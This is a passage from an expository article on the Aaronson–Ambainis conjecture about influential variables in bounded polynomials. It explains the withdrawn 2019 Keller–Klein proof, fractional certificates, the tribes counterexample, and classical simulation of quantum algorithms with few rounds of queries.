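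The influential variable may differ between restrictions. Once all the address bits of the address function are fixed, the function depends on a single data bit, which has influence 1 if it is still free. In the original function, each data bit has influence only 2^-k. To prove the full conjecture this way, Bhattacharya suggested replacing each bit of a supposed counterexample with a low-degree function of new bits, chosen so that most restrictions of the new polynomial look alike. The theorem would then rule out the counterexample, but Bhattacharya left open how to choose these functions.

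### Equivalent forms of the conjecture

Other results showed that the conjecture is equivalent to different statements. For example, O'Donnell and Zhao reduced it to the case of "one-block decoupled" polynomials. These have two groups of variables, y and z, and every term contains exactly one variable from y.

We can convert any polynomial f to this form by giving each bit two copies, one in each group. A product such as x1x2x3 becomes

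y1z2z3 + z1y2z3 + z1z2y3.

The new polynomial may take larger values than f, but for a fixed z, its absolute value is at most the sum of the changes in p caused by flipping each bit of z separately, and this sum is at most 2d^2. Dividing by 2d^2 brings its values back between -1 and 1 and lowers its variance by at most a factor of 4d^4. Before this division, y_i has the same influence as x_i, and z_i has at most d - 1 times that influence. An influential variable of the new polynomial therefore identifies an influential bit of f, with only a polynomial loss.

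The reduction makes the polynomials more regular without excluding the difficult ones. The address function already has the required form if the data bits are taken as the group y, because every term contains exactly one data bit.

Another equivalent statement is that for every ε > 0, each bounded polynomial of degree d is within mean squared distance ε of a decision tree whose depth is polynomial in d and 1/ε. If influential variables always exist, reading them one after another produces such a tree. Conversely, Bhattacharya notes that the 2005 theorem about decision trees also gives an influential variable for functions that a shallow tree only approximates.

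*Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalences for biased bits and for strings with a fixed proportion of ones. The equivalences hold for every fixed bias or proportion q strictly between 0 and 1, if the variance and influences are averages over the new distribution.

For q = 1/4, the original conjecture implies the version with independent bits. The product of two fair bits with values 0 and 1 is 1 with probability 1/4, so we can replace each bit x_i by a product a_i b_i of fair bits. This gives a bounded polynomial of degree at most 2d with the same variance. Flipping a_i has an effect only if b_i = 1, so the influence of a_i is half that of x_i, and the same holds for b_i. So if either fair bit is influential, x_i is too. A finite number of fair bits can't produce a probability such as 1/3 exactly, so other values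 of q need a further argument.

Strings with a fixed number of ones raise a different problem, because flipping a bit changes that number. Girish and colleagues therefore define influence using the polynomial's values on strings outside the set too. This is natural for quantum algorithms, which have an acceptance probability on every string. One could instead define influence by swapping two bits, which preserves the number of ones. The average squared change from a swap is at most four times the largest influence, so a version of the conjecture with swaps would be at least as strong.

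They also proved the corresponding equivalences for the simulation of quantum algorithms. One of their tools is a bound for two random strings that differ at each position with probability at most γ, whatever the first string is. On average, the acceptance probability of a T-query quantum algorithm differs between the two strings by at most 4T√γ. For 10 queries and γ = 10^-6, the bound is 0.04, so a small change in the distribution has little effect on the algorithm.

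Before these results, it wasn't even clear that the polynomial conjecture for strings with a fixed number of ones would imply a simulation on those same strings. The equivalences meant that proving the conjecture for any one of the distributions would prove it for all of them. Girish and colleagues still described the conjecture as a central open problem when they released their paper in September 2026.

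## What happened to the proof announced in 2019?

In November 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the full conjecture. They withdrew it about three weeks later, because their proof of one lemma established less than they had claimed.

### The announcement

Keller had already proved, with Filmus and others, the bound of d^2 on the sum of the L1 influences. He and Klein posted their preprint, *Quantum speedups need structure*, on 9 November 2019. Their main theorem was the conjecture itself, for functions of degree d with values between -1 and 1. By Aaronson and Ambainis's earlier argument, it would have implied the simulation conjecture for every quantum algorithm.

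The preprint was only 19 pages long. Aaronson had meant to study it in detail before writing about it, but with two young children he got stuck at the reading stage for a week, and he announced the result on his blog on 17 November anyway. He expected the proof to hold up because it covered all the earlier results he knew a proof would have to cover and used the concepts he thought it would need.

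The classical simulation of a quantum algorithm with T queries apparently needed about T^18 queries, so doubling T would multiply the classical count by 262,144. (The sharper form of Turturean's later bound grows only as T^7.) Aaronson called the blowup "quite enormous" but thought others could almost certainly reduce it.

For random oracles, any polynomial bound would be enough. The result would have explained why nobody had managed to separate P from BQP relative to a random oracle. Aaronson compared it to work from around 2000 by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth, which gave the same kind of explanation for P and NP ∩ coNP. NP ∩ coNP is the class of problems for which both yes and no answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

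### The strategy

On 20 November Aaronson read the whole paper and added a one-paragraph summary of the method to his post. Keller and Klein tried to prove an equivalent form of the conjecture, that every bounded polynomial f of degree d has a decision tree of moderate depth that approximates it on most strings.

They began with a random restriction, which weakens the high-degree part of f. If each bit stays free with probability 1/4, for example, a product of 20 bits keeps five free bits on average, and the chance that all 20 stay free is about one in a trillion. The restricted polynomial behaves much like one of lower degree, which is easier to analyse.

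In this simpler function, Keller and Klein looked for a small "coalition" of variables instead of a single influential one. A coalition is a set of variables that substantially shifts the function's average when fixed to certain values. For example, the majority of 101 bits has an average of 0.5. Setting one bit to 1 raises the average only to about 0.54, but setting ten bits to 1 raises it to about 0.85.

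They then repeated the search on smaller subfunctions, with n/4 variables, n/8 variables and so on. To show that the search would not find too many coalitions, they needed a quantity that falls each time it finds one, and they used block sensitivity.

For a Boolean-valued function, the block sensitivity at a string x is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the function's value. The natural version for other functions adds up the sizes of the changes. For the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x4 + 0.2x1x2 + 0.1x3 at the string 0000, flipping bit 4 changes the value by 0.5 and flipping bit 3 changes it by 0.1. Flipping bit 1 or bit 2 alone does nothing, but flipping both changes the value by 0.2. The block sensitivity at 0000 is therefore 0.8, while the changes from single flips add up to 0.6.

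Block sensitivity suits this purpose for three reasons:

- It can't be large. Fix a string and some non-overlapping groups, and treat each group as a single switch that flips all its bits together. The result is a bounded polynomial of degree at most d in the switches. For values between 0 and 1, the changes from single flips of such a polynomial add up to at most 2d^2 at every string, so the block sensitivity is at most 2d^2 too.
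- A strong coalition makes it large on average. Setting the coalition's bits to the biasing values amounts to flipping whichever of them had other values, and this moves the function by at least the size of the bias on average.
- If it is close to 0 at even one string x, the function is nearly constant. Any other string y differs from x in some group of bits, and flipping that group turns x into y, so f(y) must be close to f(x).

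Keller and Klein put the block sensitivities at all the inputs into one vector and tracked its norm, a measure of its overall size. According to Aaronson's summary, each new coalition lowers the norm a little, and this can happen only about d^2 times before the function is nearly constant. Aaronson and Ambainis had used the same kind of argument for their classical simulation, where each query uses up part of a limited total influence.

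The proof was meant to produce a decision tree approximating f to within ε, with depth polynomial in d, 1/ε and log n, although the conjecture allows no dependence on n. The logarithm probably comes from the shrinking subfunctions, since a trillion variables can be halved only about 40 times before one is left.

The junta theorem of Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues solves this problem by allowing n to be replaced with the size of the junta, which is at most 2^O(d)/ε^2. The exponential is acceptable because the depth depends only on the logarithm of this size, which is about d plus a multiple of log(1/ε).

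### The gap in Lemma 5.3

A coalition alone is not enough to build a good decision tree. In the majority example, all ten chosen bits equal 1 on only one string in 1,024. On most strings, those bits are a mixture of zeros and ones, which reveals much less about the majority. A good tree has to read bits that leave little variance due to the ones it skips.

Lemma 5.3 was supposed to provide a statement of this kind, but Paata Ivanisvili, who proved the conjecture for one class of polynomials in 2026, noticed that the lemma's proof did not establish one. Aaronson reported the problem in *Two updates* on 2 December 2019, and in the comments he quoted Keller's explanation of what had gone wrong.

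The lemma involves a set S of bits and a smaller set J inside it. Write R for the bits of S that are not in J. Keller and Klein claimed that

the average of (the average of f over the bits in R)^2 > the average of f^2 - ε,

where the outer average on the left is over the bits outside S. The last line of their proof showed only that

the average of f^2 over the bits in R and the bits outside S > the average of f^2 - ε.

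The first inequality, which was proved, averages over R before squaring, while the second, which was claimed, squares first. Their left-hand sides differ by the variance of f when only the bits in R change, averaged over the bits outside S. The claimed inequality therefore limits how much f can depend on the bits in R, but the proved one does not.

Keller illustrated this with functions that take only two values. If those values are -1 and 1, then f^2 is always 1, and the proved inequality holds for any choice of S and J, but the claimed inequality holds only for particular choices of J.

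A two-bit example shows the difference between the two inequalities. Let the bits take the values -1 and 1, let S contain both of them, and let J contain only bit 1, so that R contains only bit 2. For f = x1, averaging over bit 2 changes nothing, and both inequalities hold. For f = x1x2, reading bit 1 gives a decision tree no information about the value of f, and averaging over bit 2 gives 0. The proved inequality still holds, but the claimed one becomes 0 > 1 - ε, which is false for every ε below 1.

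Sreejata Kishor Bhattacharya, who later proved the theorem about random restrictions, suggested in the comments on Aaronson's post that Keller and Klein had wrongly applied a rule about averages to f^2. If a polynomial contains no power of a bit higher than the first, setting that bit to 0 gives the same result as averaging over its values -1 and 1. But f^2 does contain higher powers. For f = x1, setting the bit to 0 in x1^2 gives 0, but the average of x1^2 is 1.

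Aaronson asked whether this was the same flaw Keller had described. Mathematically, it is the same confusion. Setting bits to 0 in f^2 gives the square of an average, while averaging f^2 gives the average of a square.

This shows only that Keller and Klein had not proved the lemma, not that it was false for the sets J they had in mind. But the rest of the paper depended on the lemma. In their withdrawal notice, also dated 2 December, they wrote that the flaw "collapses the entire argument", thanked Ivanisvili and apologised to the community. The 2019 preprint therefore proves nothing about the conjecture, although its main theorem turned out to be true.

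### How the error got past expert readers

Aaronson had endorsed the proof 12 days before the withdrawal. After reading the whole paper, he described his understanding as reasonable but imperfect, and called the proof "great". He had taken some standard facts on faith, including some about noise and the hypercontractive inequality, but the flaw was in one of the paper's own lemmas. He was embarrassed to have missed it, though slightly less so because most of the experts in discrete Fourier analysis had missed it too.

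His summary suggests how this can happen. It clearly explains the restrictions, the coalitions and the falling norm, and the explanation makes equally good sense whether or not Lemma 5.3 is true. A reader checking whether the strategy could work may not notice that the last line of a proof takes an average and a square in a different order from the claim.

One commenter asked whether Aaronson's difficulty in following the paper should have been a warning. Aaronson said no, because he had had the same difficulty with many correct proofs. The preprint also showed none of the "Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough Is Wrong", a checklist he had written for judging such announcements. The computer scientist William Gasarch proposed adding a sign in the authors' favour, that they withdraw the paper when someone shows them a mistake, as Keller and Klein had done at once.

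Expert reading caught the flaw within weeks of the preprint's appearance because one reader, Ivanisvili, compared the lemma's statement with what its proof established. The approval of the other readers, including the person who had posed the conjecture, was weak evidence that any of them had done the same. A proof assistant makes this comparison for every lemma and would have rejected a proof that ended with the wrong inequality. Turturean had the 2026 proof checked this way, using Lean.

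In December 2019 Keller and Klein were trying to repair their argument. The conjecture was still open in 2026, when Turturean called their preprint an "elegant attempt" and took a different approach. But the bound on block sensitivity did not depend on the faulty lemma, and Turturean's proof uses a fractional version of that bound.

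## How did fractional certificates open a new route?

A certificate is a set of bits that fixes a function's value at a given input, and it is closely related to block sensitivity. In *Fractional certificates for bounded functions*, Lovett and Zhang (2022) planned to prove the conjecture with a fractional version of certificates, but the plan needed a geometric inequality that turned out to be false. The 2026 proof still relies on fractional certificates, using a bound from an intervening paper about a different problem.

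### Certificates for Boolean-valued functions

Suppose that f takes only the values 0 and 1. A certificate for f at an input x is a set of bits whose values in x determine f(x), whatever the other bits are. If f is the majority of three bits and x is 111, any two bits form a certificate. The bits that a decision tree for f reads on x also form a certificate, because the tree outputs f(x) without reading the rest.

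A fractional certificate at x gives every bit a non-negative weight. Whenever flipping a group of bits in x changes the value of f, the weights in that group must add up to at least 1. The size of the certificate is the sum of all the weights. An ordinary certificate of k bits is the special case with weight 1 on each of those bits and 0 elsewhere, so its size is k.

At the input 111, the majority of three bits changes only if at least two bits flip. Weight 1/2 on each bit is therefore enough, for a total of 3/2, while an ordinary certificate needs two bits. For 101 bits that all equal 1, an ordinary certificate needs 51 bits, while weight 1/51 on every bit gives a fractional certificate of total weight 101/51, just under 2. At a string with 51 ones and 50 zeros, flipping any one of the ones changes the majority, so each of them needs weight 1 and the total is 51, the same as for an ordinary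 certificate.

The least cost can vary a good deal between inputs. For the AND of two bits, it is 2 at one input and 1 at the other three:

| Input | Flips that change the value | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | bit 1, bit 2, or both | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 01 | bit 1 alone | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 10 | bit 2 alone | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 00 | both bits together | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

Avishay Tal and, independently, Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan introduced fractional certificates for Boolean-valued functions. Aaronson had earlier defined randomized certificates, whose complexity is the same up to a constant factor. Suppose a checker expects an unknown string to be x and wants to make sure that f has the value f(x) on it. The checker reads one bit, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. If f has a different value on the string, the bits that differ from x carry weight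 at least 1 out of a total of K, so the checker finds a discrepancy with probability at least 1/K. About K checks are enough to be fairly sure. For example, if f is the majority function and x consists of 101 ones, a single check finds a discrepancy more than half the time in any string with a majority of zeros.

### Certificates for bounded functions

For a Boolean-valued function, the worst-case sizes of ordinary and fractional certificates are within a polynomial of each other. This can fail for functions with values between 0 and 1, and the average of n bits is the simplest example. An ordinary certificate that fixes the average of a million bits to within 0.1 can leave out at most 100,000 zeros and 100,000 ones, so it needs at least 800,000 bits.

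The fractional version adapts much better. A fractional certificate for a function p at x consists of non-negative weights such that, for every string y,

|p(x) - p(y)| ≤ the total weight of the bits where y differs from x.

Flipping k of the n bits changes their average by at most k/n, so a weight of 1/n on every bit is enough. These weights add up to 1 at every input, however large n is. No smaller total is possible, because flipping any single bit changes the average by 1/n, so each bit needs a weight of at least 1/n.

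Turturean calls such a list of weights a row. Taking one row for each input gives a matrix with a column for each bit. A bit's weight at x is at least the change that flipping that bit alone would cause, so the average of its column is at least its L1 influence.

The address function shows why these weights can replace a decision tree. At each input, the bits that its tree reads form a certificate. With 20 address bits, the certificate contains only 21 bits, although there are about a million data bits. Fractional certificates exist for every function, including those that no shallow tree computes exactly, so the only question is how much total weight they need.

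### Lovett and Zhang's bound

Lovett and Zhang proved the first general bound on this cost for bounded polynomials of low degree. Their certificates ignore small changes: a group of bits needs total weight 1 only if flipping it changes p by at least a tolerance ε. They showed that the least cost at every input is at most a constant times

d^8 × (log n)^16 / ε^4.

This holds at every input, whereas the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture leads only to decision trees that are accurate on most inputs. The junta theorem can remove the dependence on n, as in Keller and Klein's attempt.

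The proof starts from the known bound of about d^2 on block sensitivity, which adds up the changes from flipping non-overlapping groups of bits. The fractional version lets the groups overlap. Each group gets a fraction, and for any bit, the fractions of the groups containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible sum of each group's fraction times the change from flipping that group. For the majority of three bits at the input 111, flipping any pair changes the output. Only one pair fits without overlap, so the block sensitivity is 1. With overlap allowed, all three pairs can get the fraction 1/2, which gives a fractional block sensitivity of 3/2.

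That is also the smallest possible size of a fractional certificate at 111. Choosing the best weights and choosing the best fractions are both linear programs, problems of optimizing a sum under linear constraints. The two programs are dual to each other, so their optimal values are equal.

Lovett and Zhang therefore had to show that allowing overlaps doesn't help too much. They picked groups at random according to each group's fraction. Since no bit belongs to too many groups, the picked groups overlap little, and deleting the shared bits makes them disjoint. After a suitable change to the input, at least half of these trimmed groups still change p noticeably.

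Trimming weakens the changes by up to a factor of 3, so the argument compares the costs at two tolerances. Finding tolerances with similar costs may require dividing ε by as much as (log n)^4. The final bound contains the fourth power of this divisor, which explains the exponent 16.

### From weights to distances

The next part of the plan was geometric. For an input x, let Y be the set of strings on which p differs from p(x) by at least ε. The convex hull of Y is the set of all weighted averages of strings in Y, so its points have coordinates between 0 and 1. The maximum-norm distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate.

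If x has a certificate of total weight K, then its distance from the hull of Y is at least 1/K. This follows from picking a bit at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Each string in Y differs from x at that bit with probability at least 1/K, so any average of these strings differs from x by at least 1/K in expectation, and therefore by at least 1/K in some coordinate. For the majority of three bits at 111, the nearest point in the hull is the average of 100, 010 and 001. Its coordinates are all 1/3, so its distance from 111 is 2/3, which is exactly 1/K for a certificate of total weight K = 3/2.

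In 1995, Michel Talagrand published a concentration inequality for Euclidean distances to convex hulls. If every string in a set X is at least λ from the convex hull of a set Y, then the fraction of all strings that are in X, multiplied by the fraction that are in Y, is at most e^(-λ²/4). So if X and Y each contain a quarter of all strings, some string in X is within about 3.3 of the hull of Y, no matter how many bits the strings have.

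Lovett and Zhang used this to show that many inputs have a small sensitive group of bits. If the variance of p is at least a constant times ε, then on at least a fraction ε of all inputs, flipping some group of at most about K² log(1/ε) bits changes p by at least ε. The conjecture would also imply this result but doesn't follow from it, because the group may differ from input to input, so there may be no single bit with much influence.

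### The conjectured inequality

To find one bit that matters on many inputs, Lovett and Zhang proposed an analogue of Talagrand's inequality for the maximum norm. Two examples motivated it:

- Let X contain the strings with x1 = 0 and Y those with x1 = 1. Every string in X has distance 1 from the hull of Y, the largest distance possible.
- Let X contain the strings with at most n/2 - √n ones and Y those with at least n/2 + √n ones. From a string on the boundary of X, one can reach Y by turning any 2√n zeros into ones. Averaging over all the ways to do this spreads the change thinly. For a million bits, it moves no coordinate by more than about 0.004.

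Both pairs of sets are large, but only the subcubes depend on an influential bit. Lovett and Zhang conjectured that this always explains the difference. Suppose that flipping any single bit moves at most a fraction τ of the strings in X out of X, and likewise for Y. Then, under their conjecture, some string in X is within a fixed power of τ of the hull of Y.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture would then follow. Let X contain the inputs where p is below a threshold somewhat under its mean, and let Y contain those where p is above a threshold somewhat over it. Because the certificates are small, every string in X is away from the hull of Y, so some bit must be influential for X or for Y. Flipping that bit often moves p across one of the two thresholds. The thresholds can be chosen so that few inputs have values just beyond the one crossed, so the flip must often change p by a noticeable amount.

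A second idea in the 2022 paper was that small sensitive groups might exist at every input, not just at many. This too would have implied the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but it fails for a polynomial of degree 2, the product of x1 and the average of all n bits. That polynomial has variance about 1/16, yet when n is a million, flipping any 1,000 bits of the all-zeros string changes its value by at most 0.001. The abstract of the conference version, *Fractional Certificates for Bounded Functions* (2023), mentions only the conjecture based on Talagrand's inequality.

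### Why the tribes function refutes it

That conjecture is also false. Both Turturean and Blanc et al. report the same kind of counterexample, the tribes function, which is an OR of many small ANDs. Its input is w × 2^w bits, split into 2^w tribes of w bits each. The function equals 1 if at least one tribe is all ones, and 0 otherwise.

For w = 10 there are 1,024 tribes and 10,240 bits. Each tribe is all ones with probability 1/1,024, so the function equals 0 on about 37 percent of strings. Let X be the set of strings where it equals 1, and Y the set where it equals 0.

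A string in X has a short certificate, the ten bits of a tribe that is all ones. Every string in Y has a zero in that tribe. Any average of strings in Y is therefore at most 9/10 in at least one of those ten coordinates, so the string in X is at distance at least 1/10 from the hull of Y.

But the influences are tiny. Flipping a bit matters only if the other nine bits in its tribe are ones and no other tribe is all ones, which happens with probability about 0.0007. Lovett and Zhang measure influence by the share of X or of Y that a flip moves out of that set, and by this measure no influence exceeds 1/1,023.

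Larger tribes make the mismatch worse. For w = 20, the distance is 1/20 while every influence is below one in a million. In general, the distance is 1/w and the influences are at most 1/(2^w - 1), so any fixed power of the influences falls far below the distance as w grows.

The failure occurs only on inputs where the function equals 0. On such an input, every tribe contains a zero, and turning all the zeros of any one tribe into ones changes the value. A certificate's weights must therefore add up to at least 1 in each tribe. Since the tribes don't overlap, its total weight is at least the number of tribes. For w = 10, every certificate for such an input has a total weight of at least 1,024. If X and Y trade places, the distance is therefore only 1/1,024, which is consistent with the small influences.

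The tribes function does not contradict the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, since its degree equals its number of bits. Turturean points out that the function refutes the inequality for arbitrary sets, but not for sets that come from low-degree polynomials, the only ones Lovett and Zhang needed. Such polynomials have small certificates at every input, whether the value there is high or low. An inequality that accounts for certificate size at both high and low values could therefore still work, and Turturean's proof uses one.

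### A bound that does not depend on n

The bound on the cost also improved, in a paper that was not trying to find influential variables. Agarwal and Ben-David (2024), in *Oracle Separations for the Quantum-Classical Polynomial Hierarchy*, proved that every bounded polynomial of degree d has, at every input, a fractional certificate of cost at most

(π²/4) × d^2,

or about 2.5d^2. For degree 10 this is 247, whether the polynomial has a hundred bits or a trillion. The bound also covers changes of every size at once. Dividing by ε converts it to Lovett and Zhang's kind of certificate, so their d^8 × (log n)^16/ε^4 becomes d^2/ε, up to a constant.

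The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that generalize NP by alternating "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. Agarwal and Ben-David studied a version in which a quantum computer does the final check. They proved that, with probability 1, this hierarchy never stops growing relative to a random oracle.

They needed to show that a quantum query algorithm becomes simple once most of its input bits are fixed. For an algorithm, one can measure how much of its querying goes to each position. They wanted the same result for polynomials, which make no queries, so they used the weights of a fractional certificate in place of this measure.

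### How the proof works

The proof adapts a method that Anurag Anshu, Ben-David and Srijita Kundu had used for Boolean-valued functions, building on work by Tal. By duality, it is enough to bound the fractional block sensitivity at each input x. For non-overlapping groups, the bound d^2 was already known from a version of Markov's inequality for polynomials. The remaining task is to handle overlapping groups, and the following outline uses Turturean's slightly simpler arrangement:

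1. Choose a large number N and make a list in which each group appears about N times its fraction. Every bit then belongs to at most N entries of the list, and the changes for all the entries add up to about N times the fractional block sensitivity.
2. Give each entry its own on-off switch. Build a new polynomial in these switches that equals p(x) when all of them are off. When exactly one is on, it equals the value of p after flipping the corresponding group.
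3. Apply the bound for single flips to the new polynomial. The switches are separate variables, so the overlaps no longer matter.

The difficulty is deciding what happens to a bit when several of its switches are on. If bits take the values -1 and 1, flipping a bit multiplies it by -1. The new polynomial must therefore multiply each bit by a number that equals 1 when none of the bit's switches is on and -1 when exactly one is. When more are on, the multiplier can be any number between -1 and 1, because p stays between 0 and 1 even at the resulting fractional points.

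Multiplying by -1 for every switch that is on would satisfy these conditions, but the multiplier could have degree N. The changes from single switches would add up to at most (dN)^2. Dividing this bound by N would leave d^2 × N, which grows without limit as N increases.

Chebyshev polynomials do the same job with a much lower degree. The Chebyshev polynomial T of degree m satisfies T(cos θ) = cos(mθ). It therefore stays between -1 and 1 on the interval from -1 to 1, equals 1 at the right end, and drops to -1 at cos(π/m), which is very close to that end. Let c = 1 - cos(π/m), and take as the multiplier

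T(1 - c × the number of the bit's switches that are on).

The multiplier is T(1) = 1 with no switch on and T(cos(π/m)) = -1 with one switch on. With more switches on, it stays between -1 and 1 as long as cN is at most 2. Since c is about π²/(2m²), a degree m of about (π/2)√N is enough. For N = 100, degree 16 suffices instead of degree 100.

The new polynomial has degree at most dm, so the changes from its single switches add up to at most (dm)^2. Because m grows as the square root of N, this is about (π²/4) × d^2 × N. Dividing by N gives the bound, and the rounding errors vanish as N grows.

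Turturean's paper includes a self-contained proof with a constant twice as large, because it uses Markov's inequality directly instead of the sharper bound by Filmus and colleagues. No proof could improve the exponent. Applying a degree-d Chebyshev polynomial to the average of many bits and rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1 gives a polynomial whose least cost at one input approaches d^2. The best possible constant therefore lies between 1 and π²/4.

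With this bound, the conjecture would follow from a more general statement that doesn't involve polynomials, namely that a function has an influential variable if its variance isn't too small and it has small fractional certificates at every input. This was already known for Boolean-valued functions, because those with small certificates have shallow decision trees and the 2005 theorem then applies. Turturean's proof establishes it for real-valued functions. Blanc and colleagues note that the bound on certificates is the only step that uses the polynomial's degree.

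## Could the quantum claim be proved without the polynomial conjecture?

Aaronson and Ambainis ended their paper by suggesting that someone might prove the simulation conjecture without their conjecture about polynomials, by reasoning directly about quantum algorithms. The polynomial for an acceptance probability does not show how the algorithm computed it, so the conjecture about polynomials might have been much harder to prove than the quantum claim.

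Blanc and colleagues took up this suggestion in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, less than three months before the announcement of the full proof. They proved the simulation conjecture for quantum algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of rounds.

### Query weights and the hybrid method

Just before a query, a quantum computer is in a superposition of configurations, each of which includes a position to query. The weight of bit i in that query is the probability that a measurement then would find position i. These weights add up to 1. The query weight of bit i on an input x is the sum of its weights over all T queries, so the query weights of all the bits add up to T. For example, the one-query algorithm for the parity of two bits gives each bit a query weight of 1/2.

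Query weights depend on the algorithm, not just on its acceptance probability. If an algorithm makes an extra query to bit 7 and ignores the answer, the query weight of bit 7 rises by 1, but the acceptance probability and all the influences stay the same.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani introduced query weights in the 1990s as part of the hybrid method, which limits how well an algorithm can tell two inputs apart. When the same algorithm runs on two inputs x and y, both runs start in the same state. A query acts differently in the two runs only at positions where x and y differ, so it moves the states apart by at most twice the square root of its weight on those positions. If the algorithm accepts x with probability at least 2/3 and y with probability at most 1/3, the final states must be at least 0.34 apart. The sum of the square roots over all queries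 must therefore be at least 0.17.

This is enough to show that Grover's search algorithm is essentially optimal. Let x consist of n zeros. The query weights on x add up to T, so some bit has a query weight of at most T/n. Let y be the string in which only that bit is 1. The square roots of the bit's weights in the T queries add up to at most √(T × T/n) = T/√n, so T must be at least 0.17√n, or about 170 for a million bits. Bennett and the others proved a bound of this kind before Grover found the algorithm that matches it.

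The method also turns query weights into fractional certificates. If an algorithm accepts x and rejects y in the sense above, the bits where x and y differ have a total query weight of at least 0.028/T on x. Multiplying all the query weights by about 35T therefore gives a fractional certificate that distinguishes accepted strings from rejected ones. Its size is about 35T^2, which is quadratic in T, just as Agarwal and Ben-David's bound for polynomials is quadratic in the degree.

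### The conjecture about heavy bits

Suppose a T-query algorithm accepts with probability at least 2/3 on at least a fraction b of all strings, and with probability at most 1/3 on at least a fraction b. Blanc and colleagues conjectured that some bit then has a query weight, averaged over all strings, of at least a fixed power of b/T. The conjecture rules out an algorithm that spreads its queries evenly over a long input, because each of the n bits would then have an average weight of only T/n.

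The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies this one. Flipping bit i changes the acceptance probability only if the algorithm has put some weight on that bit, and the hybrid method shows that the influence of bit i is at most 16T times its average query weight. The acceptance probability has variance at least b/36, because it is far from its mean on at least a fraction b of the strings. Turturean's theorem therefore guarantees a bit with an average query weight of at least

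(b/(72T))^7 / (16T).

A bit with large influence must also have a large query weight, but a bit can have a large query weight and no influence. The conjecture about query weights was therefore at least as easy to prove, and it is still strong enough for the simulation.

The classical algorithm works as before, except that it reads the bit with the largest average query weight instead of the largest influence. The total query weight, which starts at T, takes the place of the total influence, so if the algorithm reads only bits with average query weight above η, it reads at most T/η bits on average. A more careful argument shows that about T^2 × log(1/δ)/η^2 queries are enough on all but a fraction δ of the strings.

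When no bit with such a weight remains, the conjecture implies that the acceptance probability can't be both high on many strings and low on many others. It could still vary by less, for example between 0.50 and 0.55. To handle these smaller variations, Blanc and colleagues imagine running about 1/ε^2 copies of the quantum algorithm and answering yes if the number that accept exceeds a suitable threshold. This turns a difference of order ε into the difference between 1/3 and 2/3. Running the copies multiplies each query weight by at most the number of copies, so the conjecture also limits the small variations.

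### Algorithms that make all their queries at once

A round is a batch of queries that an algorithm makes at the same time, before it has any of the answers. The number of rounds is the query model's version of circuit depth, the number of steps a quantum computer must carry out one after another.

One round of queries is enough for the best-known quantum speedups. The quantum algorithms for Simon's problem, period finding and Forrelation can each make all their queries at once, and so can Yamakawa and Zhandry's algorithm for their search problem. Before 2026, the simulation conjecture was open even for algorithms with one round of queries.

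For these algorithms, Blanc and colleagues proved their conjecture in about a page. The algorithm chooses its queries before it has seen any of the input, so the query weights are the same for every string. This makes it possible to define the distance between two strings as the total query weight of the bits where they differ. The proof has four steps:

1. By the hybrid method, every accepted string is at distance at least 0.028 from every rejected one.
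2. Any string's distances to the nearest accepted string and to the nearest rejected string therefore add up to at least 0.028. For one of the two sets, the average distance from a random string must be at least 0.014.
3. Flipping a bit changes the distance to that set by at most the bit's query weight. If all the query weights are small, McDiarmid's inequality shows that the distance is close to its average on nearly all strings.
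4. But the strings in the set itself are at distance 0, so the set must be tiny.

With the constants worked out, some bit must have query weight at least about 0.0004/(T × ln(1/b)). For instance, if an algorithm spreads a single query evenly over a million bits, then either the accepted strings or the rejected ones make up less than 10^-170 of all strings.

### More than one round

From the second round on, the query weights can depend on the input. This is a problem because the weights can all be small on average without all being small on a typical input. For example, an algorithm for the address function with 20 address bits can read all the address bits in the first round and the selected data bit in the second. Each of the roughly one million data bits then has an average query weight of about one in a million, but on every input one of them has a query weight of 1.

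The first of two difficulties is that the distance now has to be measured with different weights at each string. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't handle this, but Talagrand's inequality, which Lovett and Zhang had also used, does, provided that no single bit has a large weight on most strings.

The second difficulty is proving that this condition holds. Blanc and colleagues observed that the weight of a bit in round r is the acceptance probability of an algorithm with r - 1 rounds, which stops just before round r and measures which positions it is about to query. So if the weights in earlier rounds are small on most strings, Talagrand's inequality shows that the weight in round r rarely rises far above its average. The proof can therefore go through the rounds one by one.

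In its simplest form, this argument keeps the weights in one round below some threshold only if those in the previous round are below roughly the square of that threshold. Over ten rounds, the threshold is squared nine times, so the weights in the first round must be below roughly the 512th power of the threshold for the last.

The final version considers the probability that a round's batch includes at least one bit from a set of m bits, for large m, instead of looking at single bits. The threshold then has to shrink only by a constant factor from each round to the one before. The sets have to grow by a factor polynomial in T, but this is a much smaller loss than repeated squaring.

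The result is a classical simulation of every quantum algorithm that makes T queries in k rounds. It estimates the acceptance probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the strings, and the number of classical queries is at most

2^O(k^2) × (T × log(1/δ)/ε)^O(k).

For any fixed k, this bound is polynomial in T, and it improves on the older bound of 2^O(T) as long as k is at most about √T. As a rough illustration, for 10,000 queries in ten rounds, the new bound is about 10^70 and the old one about 10^3010, if we ignore ε and δ and set the unknown constants in the exponents to 1.

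Neither number is practical, but the theorem limits which quantum algorithms could still have had a large advantage on typical inputs. A superpolynomial speedup would have needed a number of rounds that grows with the size of the problem, and an exponential one would have needed polynomially many rounds. Large speedups are the most likely to outweigh the overhead of quantum error correction, but that overhead also makes long sequences of steps hard to carry out.

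The method doesn't settle the general case, because the argument loses another factor polynomial in T for each round. An algorithm that makes its queries one at a time, as Grover's does, has k = T, so the bound becomes 2^O(T^2), which is worse than the old one. Blanc and colleagues later improved the dependence on T and k to T^O(k), with a classical algorithm that also needs only k rounds. This is still exponential when k is close to T.

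### Two other results from the same months

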